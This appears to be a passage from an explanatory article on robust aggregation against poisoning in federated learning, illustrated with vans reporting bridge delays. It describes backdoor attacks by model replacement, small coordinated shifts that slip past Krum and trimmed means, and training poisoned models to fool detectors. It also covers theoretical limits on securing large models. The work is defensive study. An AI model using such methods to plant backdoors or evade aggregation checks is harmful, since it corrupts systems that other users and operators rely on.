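The 1/√m term shrinks as more units join, which is the usual benefit of pooling, but the α term does not. With a poisoned share of 1%, the two terms are equal at 10,000 units, and adding more units beyond that helps very little. Yin and colleagues also show that the trimmed mean comes close to this limit, and that the median does too when each unit holds enough data. Their proofs assume that all honest units draw their data from the same source.

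### Combining long lists of numbers

In federated learning, each report is a model update, a list with one number for every parameter. The simplest approach is to take the median or trimmed mean of each parameter separately, but the results may form a combination that no unit sent. If three units send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the result is (0, 0, 0), and the model learns nothing from any of them. Small errors in many parameters also add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that, in the worst case, the error of these rules is √d times the best possible error, where d is the number of parameters, which is 1,000 times for a model with a million parameters.

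Other rules treat each update as a single point in a space with d dimensions. The geometric median is the point v that minimizes the total distance to all the updates x₁ to xₙ:

‖v − x₁‖ + ‖v − x₂‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖

Each update in effect pulls v towards itself with the same strength, regardless of distance, so a minority of units cannot pull harder by sending extreme values. The breakdown point is again 50%.

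Norm clipping is the closest equivalent of the 30-minute cap. The server chooses a maximum length M, shrinks every longer update to that length without changing its direction, and averages the results:

clipped update = x × min(1, M/‖x‖)

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects one update close to many others. A simpler version selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to the rest, but two attackers can defeat it. Suppose one van at the bridge reports 1,000 minutes and another reports 20.3, which is the average of all 62 reports. The report closest to the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the service selects 20.3 and closes the bridge.

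Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. If the server receives n updates and expects at most f bad ones, it gives each update the score

s(i) = sum of the squared distances from update i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours

and selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, n is 62 and f is 2, so the server compares each report with its 58 nearest neighbours. Every honest report has 59 others identical to it and scores zero, while the report of 20.3 minutes scores over 15,000. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works if 2f + 2 is less than n and the honest updates vary little enough. With 68 updates, it can tolerate up to 32 bad ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, a 2022 paper, describes a small change that raises the limit to just under half, the most that any such rule can tolerate.

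### One update that replaces the model

Most of these rules respond to the fact that a plain average of updates is very easy to take over. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call their attack model replacement. Suppose the server averages 100 updates in each round. Late in training, the honest updates are small and largely cancel out. An attacker who wants to turn the current model G into a model X sends

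100 × (X − G)

The server divides this by 100, adds it to G and gets approximately X. The attacker can train X to do the normal task well and also contain a backdoor, so its overall accuracy doesn't have to fall.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier and on a program that predicts the next word. After one attacker was selected in one round, the model gave the attacker's answer in every backdoor test. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them reached 50% success on the backdoor. An attacker who could only change the training data on the devices needed 400 participants to reach the same rate.

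Norm clipping limits this attack. If honest updates have a length of about 1 and the server clips longer ones to that length, a single attacker among 100 can move the model by at most 0.01 in a round. An attacker who takes part in many rounds can still move it gradually, unless the honest updates pull it back.

The server may also be unable to inspect individual updates. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. This protects users, because an update can reveal the data behind it, but it also prevents the server from sorting updates, measuring the distances between them or tracing a bad one to its sender. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that inspection might not help even if it were possible, because an attacker can train the false model to look normal to a known detector.

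Researchers still disagree about how practical the attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over several rounds, because it requires a more powerful attacker. According to the paper, a backdoor from a single client may also gradually fade as honest training continues, but in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, the backdoor lasted for many rounds.

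### Small shifts in the same direction

Krum and the trimmed mean exclude values far from the rest, so an attacker can try to evade them by staying close. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far a group of attackers can move each parameter without standing out.

Suppose 24 of 50 units are malicious. They need two more for a majority of 26, so they all report a value that at least two honest units will probably exceed. The median then equals the attackers' value. Baruch and colleagues calculate that this value can be 1.75 standard deviations above the honest units' average. However, they treat the two units as a share of all 50, when only 26 are honest. Using 26 gives 1.43, which is consistent with the formula in a later benchmark in *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

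With a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a shift of 1.43 standard deviations would raise the median delay at the bridge to 6.9 minutes, and the route would stay open. The same shift does much more damage in a neural network, because the attackers can apply it to every parameter at once. If σ is the standard deviation of each parameter among the honest updates, and z is the size of the attackers' shift in standard deviations, the typical squared distances are

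- between two honest updates: 2dσ²
- between an honest update and a malicious one: (1 + z²)dσ²
- between two malicious updates: 0

If z is below 1, a malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Krum is therefore likely to select it, and the model takes all its parameters from the attacker. Honest errors are random and cancel out over many rounds, but the attackers' errors add up because they always push in the same direction.

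In Baruch and colleagues' tests, malicious units making up 20% of the total were enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. Malicious units also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. They did not need to see other units' updates, because they used their own data to estimate the average and spread of the honest updates. This estimate works when all units hold similar data, which the defences also assume.

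Robust rules have another weakness. Most guarantee only that the result lies within a certain distance of the honest average, and late in training that average is close to zero. If the honest average for a parameter is 0.1 and the guarantee allows an error of 0.2, the result may be −0.1, which moves the model in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called inner product manipulation that exploits this weakness.

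Their benchmark covers 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings. On images of handwritten digits, subtle attacks such as these two were among the most effective. On small colour photographs, much cruder attacks, such as random noise and updates with reversed signs, were more effective. A defence that passes a test against the most sophisticated attack may therefore fail against a simple one.

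### Comparing updates with a trusted one

If many bad updates agree with one another, the server needs evidence from outside the group. In FLTrust, a method that Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, the server has a small set of clean data and computes its own update, g₀, in every round. It then gives each unit's update, gᵢ, a trust score based on the angle θᵢ between the two:

trust score = max(0, cos θᵢ)

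An update's trust score is 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's own update, 0.5 if it is 60 degrees away, and 0 if it is 90 degrees or more away. The server rescales every update to the length of its own, so a unit cannot gain influence by multiplying its update by 100. It then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

FLTrust does not require an honest majority, but many malicious updates can still outweigh a few honest ones. If ten honest updates each score 0.8 and ninety malicious ones each score 0.1, the malicious updates have a total weight of 9 and the honest ones 8. The attackers then supply more than half of the result, even though each of their updates only slightly resembles the server's.

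In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) also give the server trusted data. They prove a limit on the error that holds as long as the server and at least one unit are honest. Their method does not require knowing how many units are malicious. Like impact tests, both methods can miss a backdoor if the trusted data contain no example of its trigger.

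### How many units an attacker can realistically capture

Many of these attacks assume that the attacker controls a fifth or more of the units. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for large services. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would need 250 million phones. The paper considers 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who only change the data on devices, and 0.01% for those who take over the software and send arbitrary updates. Buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of Gboard's installations would still cost $2.5 million, at the paper's estimate of about $25 for a cheap phone. The paper adds that anyone able to break into so many phones could make more money by stealing passwords.

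They then tested attacks at these levels against the plain average, which federated systems used in practice at the time. On a set of small photographs, changing the data on 0.1% of the devices reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and sending arbitrary updates from 0.01% of the devices reduced it to 82.9%. On shopping records, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with changed data and to 76.4% with arbitrary updates. The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for a third dataset. With norm clipping, a trimmed mean or a variant of Krum that averages several updates, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of the devices compromised. Norm clipping did about as well as the more complicated rules and needed much less computation.

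The results are strong evidence that defences that need little computation protect overall accuracy when a realistic share of devices is poisoned. They are less reassuring about the plain average, which lost a substantial 9 percentage points of accuracy when one device in 10,000 was poisoned. The test conditions also favoured the defender in two ways.

The first is the number of devices per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the plain average's resilience to the server selecting only a few devices each round, which usually leaves out the compromised ones. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server selects 50, the chance of including at least one is 0.5%. Large services may select up to 5,000, which raises the chance to 39%. They acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack on the plain average.

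The other is the measure of success, which is the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in a run. A run therefore scores well even if a poisoned update later ruins the model. An operator would get that accuracy only by noticing the damage and returning to the earlier version.

The study also covers only attacks meant to reduce a model's overall accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, eight of 80,000 participants planted a backdoor. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The two findings are compatible, since a backdoor can succeed while overall accuracy hardly changes. The data-only version of the attack needed 400 participants, or 0.5%, which is five times the realistic limit for that kind of attacker.

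Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the service already keeps out Sybil attackers. *XFED* (2026) argues that infecting genuine devices with malware is a better option for attackers than creating fake accounts. In its attack, each compromised device creates its own malicious update without communicating with the others. The attacker therefore doesn't need to coordinate the devices, but still has to infect enough of them.

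### Six accounts and one kind of viewer

An attacker can control a small share of users much more easily in a small service. One tenth of a percent of the phones using Gboard would be a million phones, but in a service with 6,000 users the same share is six accounts. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks at this scale on federated recommenders, which learn what to suggest without collecting each user's history.

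The attacker wants to promote certain items to one group of users, such as health supplements to older people, without other users noticing. The attacker knows the shared part of the model and can choose a few items that the group tends to like. The malicious accounts use these items to imitate members of the group, and randomly chosen items to imitate other users. They send updates that move the promoted items closer to the group and away from the other users.

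In a film dataset with 6,040 users, an attack in which 0.1% of users were malicious put the promoted films in the top five recommendations of every targeted user who had not already seen them. The films reached the top five for only 3.8% of other users, and the usual measures of recommendation quality barely changed.

Most of the standard defences did not reliably stop the attack. Taking the median weakened it on two film datasets when only 0.1% or 0.2% of users were malicious, but made the recommendations noticeably worse and failed from about 1%, probably because few honest users send data about any one film. If 30 do, 6 attackers are a minority, but 60, or 1% of all users, are a majority. The attacker's share of the reports about the item is therefore what matters, as it was on the bridge at night. Bulyan, a rule that combines Krum with a trimmed mean, even strengthened the attack in some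 tests. Yan and colleagues think this is because it suppressed the sparse honest updates.

These were simulations on public datasets, and 0.1% is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who send arbitrary updates. But they derived that limit from the cost of breaking into large numbers of phones, so it probably does not apply to six accounts on a small service. Their argument remains convincing for attempts to sabotage a very large system as a whole, but the evidence suggests that it does not hold for targeted attacks on small groups or rarely rated items.

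### Letting separate models vote

Some defences guarantee an answer without identifying any bad report. The delivery company could divide its 1,000 vans into 50 groups of 20, train a separate model on each group's reports, and let the 50 models vote on whether to use the bridge. Suppose 35 vote to use it and 15 to avoid it. A captured van can corrupt only the model of its own group, so k captured vans can change at most k votes. In the worst case, each of these votes moves from one side to the other, and the bridge stays open as long as

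35 − k > 15 + k

This holds for up to nine captured vans, whatever they report, but a tenth could produce a tie. In general, the number of captured units must be smaller than half the difference between the two vote counts. The guarantee also holds for as many as 180 captured vans if they all belong to the same nine groups.

The guarantee varies from question to question. If the models vote 27 to 23, it covers only one captured van. The operator can at least see when a vote is close and treat the result with more caution.

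A feedback loop can weaken the guarantee over time. Suppose two captured vans change the result of the 27–23 vote. The company then sends vans from all 50 groups by another route, and every group's next reports come from that route. The attacker has now influenced the data of all 50 models while controlling vans in only two groups. The vote count doesn't prevent this because it limits only the effect of the captured vans' own reports. The company could prevent it by letting each group follow its own model's advice for a while, but some vans would then get worse advice.

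### Limiting influence with noise

Researchers developed differential privacy to hide whether any one person's data are in a dataset. It also limits influence, because a van whose participation nobody can detect from the result cannot have changed that result much. The method limits the size of each unit's contribution and adds random noise to the total. If the noise is large enough for a privacy parameter ε, changing everything that k units send can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most

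exp(k × ε)

Suppose the service averages 200 reports, each between 0 and 30 minutes. Changing one report moves the average by at most 0.15 minutes. To achieve an ε of 0.1, the service can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.15 / 0.1, or 1.5 minutes. If the true delay is 4 minutes, the noise alone will push the average above 10 and close the bridge 0.9% of the time.

An attacker who controls eight of the 200 vans can raise this probability by a factor of at most exp(0.8), or 2.2, to about 2%. With 30 vans the factor is 20 and the limit is about 18%. With 47 vans the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer constrains the attacker. If ε is larger, this happens with far fewer vans. With an ε of 1, eight vans could multiply a probability by nearly 3,000.

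The factor applies to one published result. If the service publishes a new average every hour and the same vans keep reporting, the values of ε add up. At 0.1 an hour, the total for a day is 2.4, so even one van could make some sequence of closures up to 11 times as likely. Many practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit fails, and that probability grows with the number of captured units.

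Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested participant-level differential privacy against model replacement. The defense reduced the backdoor's effect without eliminating it, and made the model less accurate at its normal task.

### How many users can change a tuned model

A third guarantee applies to language models that learn from users' preferences. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes tuning a model through a series of comparisons. The developer makes a small random change to the model, asks users which version they prefer, and keeps the winner. Only the result of each comparison affects the model, so no user can send an unusually strong signal the way the senders of scaled updates could.

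Suppose there are b comparisons, each decided by a majority of s users, and an attacker can alter m of the preferences in every comparison. Labiad and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a different model is at most

b × (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

An attacker with m votes can change the result only when the vote is nearly tied. If s users are evenly divided, the honest count typically varies by about √s/2 votes from chance alone, so with many users it is seldom within m votes of a tie. With a million users, ten comparisons and ten altered preferences in each, the bound is 8.4%.

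The formula appears to fit an attacker who always pushes towards the same side. An attacker who sees the honest votes before choosing a side is about twice as likely to change the result when users are evenly divided.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of comparisons grows. Labiad and colleagues improved two language models' results on mathematics problems using a few hundred model evaluations. With 300 comparisons and ten altered preferences in each, keeping the bound at 10% would take about 630 million users per comparison. To tolerate ten times as many altered preferences, a developer needs roughly 100 times as many users.

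In practice the risk may be lower, because the bound assumes that every comparison is close. If 51% of a million users prefer one version, an attacker has to alter 10,000 preferences to reverse the result. The comparisons that a few attackers can decide are mostly those in which users as a whole have little preference between the versions.

### What counts as one unit

These guarantees all depend on the number of captured units, and an attacker with ten accounts counts as ten units. The table shows how this affects the result if the operator allowed for only one captured unit.

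| Guarantee | What the operator must ensure | Effect of ten accounts instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 50 models | Each unit's reports reach only one model | Ten votes can change, enough to tie a 35–15 result |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | The limit covers everything a unit sends | The factor rises from 1.1 to 2.7 |
| User comparisons | Each user has one vote per comparison | The bound is seven times as high |

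The delivery company can meet these conditions with its vans' keys, but a public service can only estimate how many accounts an attacker could afford and use that estimate to choose the number of groups or the amount of noise.

The operator can gain further protection from voting by choosing how to form the groups. If the ten accounts belong to the same business customer and the operator puts all of that customer's accounts in one group, they can change only one vote. Grouping can also limit the effect of faults. If 100 of the 1,000 vans run faulty firmware and the company assigns vans to groups at random, nearly all 50 groups will probably contain at least one of them. If it groups vans by firmware version, the fault affects only five models. But vans that share a firmware version may also share a depot or type of route, so the 50 models may disagree more often even when every report is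 honest.

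## What resistance to manipulation costs

Robust rules give little influence to reports that differ from the rest. Honest units also report different things because their circumstances differ, which researchers call heterogeneity. A rule that keeps out a dishonest minority can therefore exclude accurate reports from an honest minority. The operator may also have to accept slower warnings and less privacy for the units.

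### Six heavy lorries

Suppose 6 of the 60 vehicles that cross the bridge each hour are heavy lorries, which queue for a weight check and wait 40 minutes. The other 54 vehicles still wait 4 minutes. The plain average is (54 × 4 + 6 × 40) / 60, or 7.6 minutes. The median is 4 minutes, and so is the trimmed mean that drops 10% of the reports from each end, because it removes all six lorries. The vehicles wait 456 minutes in total, but an operator who multiplied the median by 60 would estimate 240.

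The robust rules are working as designed. Six attackers who each reported 40 minutes would produce the same sixty numbers, and in that case the right answer would be 4. No formula that uses only these numbers can return 7.6 when the reports are genuine and 4 when six of them come from attackers.

The plain average does not help the lorry drivers either. It is 7.6 minutes, which is below the 10-minute threshold, so the service would send the lorries across the bridge, although a detour that adds 10 minutes would save each of them 30 overall. A separate median for lorries would be 40 minutes, and the service would divert them. But this median depends on only six honest reports. A competitor who wants the lorries stuck in the queue can lower it to 4 by adding seven false reports of 4 minutes, for a total of 13. An attacker needed sixty false reports to close the bridge to the whole fleet through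 a shared median.

### An error that no rule can remove

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, prove a general limit by exchanging the honest and dishonest units. Suppose 54 of sixty vehicles report 4 minutes and six report 40, and the service knows that six vehicles may be lying, but not which ones. If the six reports of 40 minutes are false, the honest average is 4. If they are true and six of the vehicles reporting 4 minutes are lying, the honest reports are 48 of 4 minutes and six of 40, which average 8.

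The service sees the same data in both situations and has to give the same answer. If it answers 6, it is wrong by 2 minutes either way, and any other answer is further off in one of the two cases. In general, if f of N units may be dishonest and reports can lie up to Δ on either side of a midpoint, the unavoidable error is

fΔ / (N − f)

At the bridge, f is 6, N is 60 and Δ is 18, which gives the same 2 minutes.

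Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a similar limit for training a model. Each unit computes a gradient, which describes how its own data would change the model. At the best model for the honest units as a whole, their average gradient is zero. If ζ² is the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their average, and δ is the share of dishonest units, no method can guarantee a squared average gradient below roughly

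δ × ζ²

More data or longer training does not lower this limit. It disappears if all the units are honest or if the honest ones agree perfectly. The more the honest units differ, the more easily an attacker can pass for one of them.

The limit also reduces the benefit of a large fleet. If the honest reports come from eight vans for every lorry, their standard deviation is about 11 minutes, so the typical error of their average falls to 2 minutes with roughly 30 reports. Beyond that number, the possibility that a tenth of the vehicles are sending false reports matters more than random variation, and adding vehicles in the same proportions does not remove that possibility.

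### A lower breakdown point

Heterogeneity can also reduce the number of attackers needed to defeat a rule completely. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, argue that a single number such as ζ² describes many learning problems badly, because honest units may disagree more when the model is further from its best state. They instead assume that the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their average is at most

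G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B measures how quickly it grows as the model moves away from it. They prove that no method can give a guarantee unless the dishonest share is below

1 / (2 + B²)

Even below this share, the error in the loss function can be at least

f × G² / (8μ × [n − (2 + B²)f])

Here n is the number of units, f is the number of dishonest ones, and μ measures how strongly the loss function curves. In the bridge example with a single shared figure, B is 0, μ is 1 and G² is 128. The formula gives a loss of 2, which means an error of 2 minutes if the loss is half the squared error.

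The lorry example also shows why B lowers the breakdown point. Suppose the model stores one delay for vans and another for lorries. If the lorry figure is wrong, only the lorries' reports can correct it, because the vans' data contain no information about it. When a fraction p of the honest units have data on a figure, B² is (1 − p)/p and the breakdown point is p/(1 + p). At that share, there are as many attackers as honest units with relevant data.

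| Honest units with relevant data | B² | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 9 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 1% |

For the lorries, 9.1% means six attackers alongside sixty honest vehicles, enough to match the six genuine lorries.

Allouah and colleagues observed a reduced breakdown point in an experiment with handwritten digits, in which each unit held examples of only one digit. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the units were dishonest, although under the older theory they should tolerate up to half. The experiment used only ten honest units and an extreme division of the data, so a quarter is not a general limit. Still, the result shows that an operator cannot rely on a 50% breakdown point without checking how much the honest units differ.

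### Rare groups lose without an attacker

A robust rule can also harm rare groups when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognize digits using twenty honest units, each holding different data, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, but taking the median of each parameter reached only 80.36%, and the model had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. When every unit held similar data, the median reached 97.72%, so most of the loss came from how the data were divided. Overall accuracy understates the harm to the rare digits because the common ones make up most of the test.

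Attackers can exploit this weakness without sending anything that looks false. In a mimic attack, every dishonest unit copies the updates of one honest unit. This makes the honest unit's data look more common than it is and pushes the rule further from the other units' data.

A partial remedy is to divide the reports into random groups, or buckets, average each bucket, and apply the robust rule to the averages. The table gives accuracy when the units hold different data. The two tests used different datasets, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of the attack.

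| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | 20% mimics | 20% mimics, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping starts from a guess and limits how far each update can pull the result away from it. It did well in all four tests, but the operator has to choose the limit. At the bridge, with a guess of 4 minutes and a limit of 10, each lorry would count as 14 minutes and the average would be 5. A limit of 36 would restore the average to 7.6 minutes, but would also let six attackers have the same effect as the lorries.

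Bucketing also has a drawback, because it lets an attacker control the median with fewer vehicles. If the service puts the sixty vehicles into six random buckets of ten, the median of the bucket averages is 7.6 minutes in about five cases out of six, so the lorries' reports affect the result again. But an attacker can now control the median with four captured vehicles in four different buckets, instead of the 31 needed without buckets. With s reports in each bucket, the variance among honest inputs falls by a factor of s, while the share of poisoned inputs can rise by the same factor. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that random buckets cannot guarantee less heterogeneity in every round, even without attackers. It reports smaller errors with nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with others close to it.

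The conflict largely disappears if one model can fit every honest unit's data. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the best model despite some attackers, because the honest gradients all shrink towards zero and hostile ones stand out. A model that takes the type of vehicle as an input could predict 4 minutes for vans and 40 for lorries. G would then be zero, but B² would be 9, and the proof requires B² × δ to stay below a small constant. The extra input therefore removes the permanent error, but attackers could still outnumber the lorries.

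### Whether large models can be secured

El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude from such limits that large AI models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. These models learn from enormous numbers of users who disagree, for instance about how to complete "The greatest tennis player of all time is". This disagreement can make fake accounts hard to detect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has 10¹² parameters, no rule for estimating the average of the users' updates can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶.

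That number is less alarming than it looks. It rests on the assumption that an update's length can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which makes the maximum length about a million here. An error with a squared length of 10⁶ has a length of 1,000, which is a thousandth of that maximum and about 0.001 per parameter if spread evenly. An attacker might do serious harm by concentrating the error on one behaviour, but the theorem doesn't show how much the model's answers would change.

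Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, concedes part of this objection, although he was a co-author of the earlier paper. He writes that the existing theory left it unclear whether a poisoned large model is worse than a smaller one. He then proves a stronger result for linear and logistic regression. With H honest and P poisoned examples, attackers can make training stop at any model they choose if the number of parameters is at least

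169 × (H / P)²

"The Poison of Dimensionality" shows that poisoners can manipulate a linear or logistic regression arbitrarily if it has at least 169(H/P)² parameters, where H and P are the numbers of honest and poisoned training examples. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, that threshold is 1.69 million parameters. The result assumes that the honest feature vectors are random and isotropic, and it holds even if the training uses norm clipping or the geometric median.

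In a space with D dimensions, a random honest gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the model should move, and only about 1/√D of its length points in that direction. Attackers can point all their examples in the direction they want, so each can have √D times as much effect as an honest one. With a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000. Hoang also found in experiments that reducing the number of dimensions can protect a model under attack but makes it less able to represent complicated patterns.

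The proof assumes that honest data are spread equally in all directions, which is not true of real language, and that attackers control the whole example and not just its label. It also shows that training would stay at the attacker's model if it reached it, but not that training would reach it. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a robust rule alone to protect a model with millions of parameters.

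Other researchers object that the worst-case attacker is too powerful. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues consider attackers who can falsify labels but otherwise follow the training procedure, which limits the damage each one can do. They prove that if honest units differ enough, the plain average has a smaller error bound than several leading robust rules, and that no method can improve on the average by more than a constant factor.

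In the bridge example, suppose the true average, including the lorries, is 7.6 minutes, and no attacker can report more than 40. The median is off by 3.6 minutes before anyone attacks. Seven attackers would raise the plain average by 3.4 minutes, leaving it more accurate than the median, but with eight attackers the median would be more accurate. An operator who expects few attackers and has many unusual honest units may therefore do better with limits on each report and a plain average.

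This applies only to overall error, not to targeted attacks. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues support the general concern about large models, but they used rare triggers and ordinary training, so they do not test the theorem about disagreeing users. The theory rules out a general guarantee when a system cannot tell unusual honest users from attackers, but it does not show that every large model will be easy to manipulate.

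### Slower response to real changes

The first accurate reports of a real change look like an attack. Suppose one van crosses the bridge each minute, and the service combines the last sixty reports. An accident raises the delay from 4 to 30 minutes. The table shows how many accurate reports the service needs before its estimate exceeds 10 minutes, assuming reports arrive instantly. The last column assumes that each van crossing before then loses 20 minutes compared with taking the detour.

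| Rule | Reports of 30 minutes needed | Driving time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14 | 4 h 40 min |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 18 | 6 h |
| Median | 30 | 10 h |

The same numbers of compromised vans could fake the accident, because their reports would be identical to real ones. A rule that ignores false reports from 29 vans must also ignore accurate reports from the first 29 vans to encounter a real accident. On a quiet night with six crossings an hour, the median would take five hours to respond.

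If the median covered only the last ten reports, it could shift after five new ones, but five captured vans could then close the bridge. Holding reports back for checking also adds a delay. If the service quarantines every report for half an hour, another 30 vans will join the queue and lose a total of ten hours.

Robust training can also take longer. Allouah and colleagues derive a convergence rate that includes the factor

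1 − κB²

where κ describes the quality of the robust rule and is at best f/(n − 2f). If 10% of the units are dishonest and B² is 4, the factor is 0.5, so the guarantee requires about twice as many training steps. They saw a slowdown in their experiments as well, but whether it is unavoidable remains an open question.

### Privacy against inspection

An operator can check reports most thoroughly if it sees each one, but this also reveals the most about its users. With secure aggregation, the operator sees only the sum. If 68 vans report a total wait of 720 minutes, the operator cannot tell whether eight vans falsely reported 60 minutes each while the other 60 averaged 4 minutes, or all 68 waited about 10.6 minutes.

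Revealing only totals for small groups is a compromise between hiding each driver's report and resisting false ones. If the service sees the averages of twelve groups of five vans, each report stays hidden among five, and the service can take the median of the twelve averages. But an attacker can then close the bridge with seven captured vans, each in a different group and reporting 60 minutes. The attacker would need 30 captured vans if the service saw every report. Larger groups hide each driver better but let a single false report spoil more honest ones.

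Adding noise creates a different conflict. When a trusted server adds noise to a total, as in ordinary differential privacy, the noise also limits each unit's influence. In local differential privacy, each unit randomizes its own report before sending it, so the server never needs to see the true answer. Google has used this method in Chrome, Apple in iOS and Microsoft in Windows 10, according to *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

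The local version can make poisoning easier. Suppose the service asks each van whether it waited more than 10 minutes. With a privacy parameter ε of 1, an honest van sends its true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. The service corrects for this by estimating the number of delayed vans as

(number of "yes" answers − 0.27n) / (0.73 − 0.27)

An attacker can skip the randomization and always send "yes". Each such answer adds about 1.6 vans to the estimate, while an honest delayed van adds one on average. Stronger privacy makes this worse. If ε is 0.1, each false "yes" counts as about 10.5 vans, so eight of them add 84 delayed vans to the estimate for a fleet of 68. Chance alone would typically shift the estimate for 60 honest vans by about 77. A service could therefore use such a strict setting only with a much larger fleet, and it would still have to amplify every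 answer by the same factor.

The effect also grows with the number of possible answers. Zhan and colleagues study attackers who want to change a ranking, such as a ranking of ten roads by traffic. Suppose each driver names the road with the worst traffic, and honest drivers put road A 100 votes ahead of road B. Without randomization, an attacker needs 100 fake users to close the gap. With the simplest protocol in their study and an ε of 1, about 15 are enough, because each one reduces the gap by 6.8 votes. The attacker can also get by with fewer fake users by targeting roads that are already close in the ranking.

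Operators can detect some fake users statistically or require cryptographic proofs that limit what a user can forge. A proof of correct randomization would remove the extra influence a user gains by forging the randomized output, but the user could still start with a false answer. Zhan and colleagues report that recent defences worked well against attacks on frequencies but not well enough against their attacks on rankings. Choosing a larger ε also reduces the attacker's advantage but gives users less privacy.

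### What limits on influence do to scale

Limiting each unit's influence discards some honest data. Suppose 20 vans cross the bridge ten times a day and 100 cross once, giving 300 reports. If the service counts at most two reports from each van, 140 remain. With independent errors of 2 minutes, the typical error of the average rises only from 7 to 10 seconds, while the largest share of the average that any one van can have falls from 3.3% to 1.4%.

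Limits on reported values cause more error when honest units differ. If the service caps every report at 30 minutes, the six lorries contribute 30 instead of 40, and the average is 6.6 minutes instead of 7.6. If the share of lorries stays the same, the error is 1 minute whether the fleet has sixty vehicles or 60,000. A limit well above the average report can therefore permanently misrepresent unusual units.

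### Grouping similar units

Separate advice for each group is the most direct way to protect unusual units, and it can also reduce the worst-case damage from a targeted attack. That damage depends on η, the poisoned share of the data, and d, the flexibility of the rules. When no available rule fits the honest data perfectly, the √(dη) limit from Chornomaz and colleagues applies. When one does, the error is around dη, according to earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues. If adding the type of vehicle raised d from 1 to 2 but let the model fit every honest report, the possible error with 1% of the data poisoned would fall from roughly 10% to 2%, ignoring constants.

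This benefit shrinks if one group is rare. When lorries supply 10% of the data, an attacker with 1% of all reports can control about a tenth of the evidence on lorries. Dividing the data into very small groups loses much of the benefit of pooling. The operator also has to verify who belongs to each group, because seven vans that can declare themselves lorries are as dangerous as seven fake accounts.

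A learner can use one group's data to make predictions about another if the groups are related. Chornomaz and colleagues had to rule this out in their proof by making the groups independent. Suppose lorries at similar bridges usually wait 36 minutes, and the service averages this figure with the local lorry median. Honest reports give an estimate of (40 + 36) / 2, or 38 minutes. Seven false reports lower it to (4 + 36) / 2, or 20 minutes, and the service still diverts the lorries.

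Resisting manipulation makes the service slower to learn about local differences. If the operator of the bridge abolishes the weight check and lorries really cross in 4 minutes, the service will still calculate 20 minutes and keep sending them on a detour that takes 6 minutes longer. Giving local reports more weight would correct the error sooner but would also make the attack easier.

### Trusted data for rare groups

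A few verified measurements can settle questions that anonymous reports leave open. The delivery company could put a sealed measuring device in some of its lorries, or install a roadside sensor that records how long each lorry waits. An attacker would then have to corrupt the device or sensor, because adding accounts would not help.

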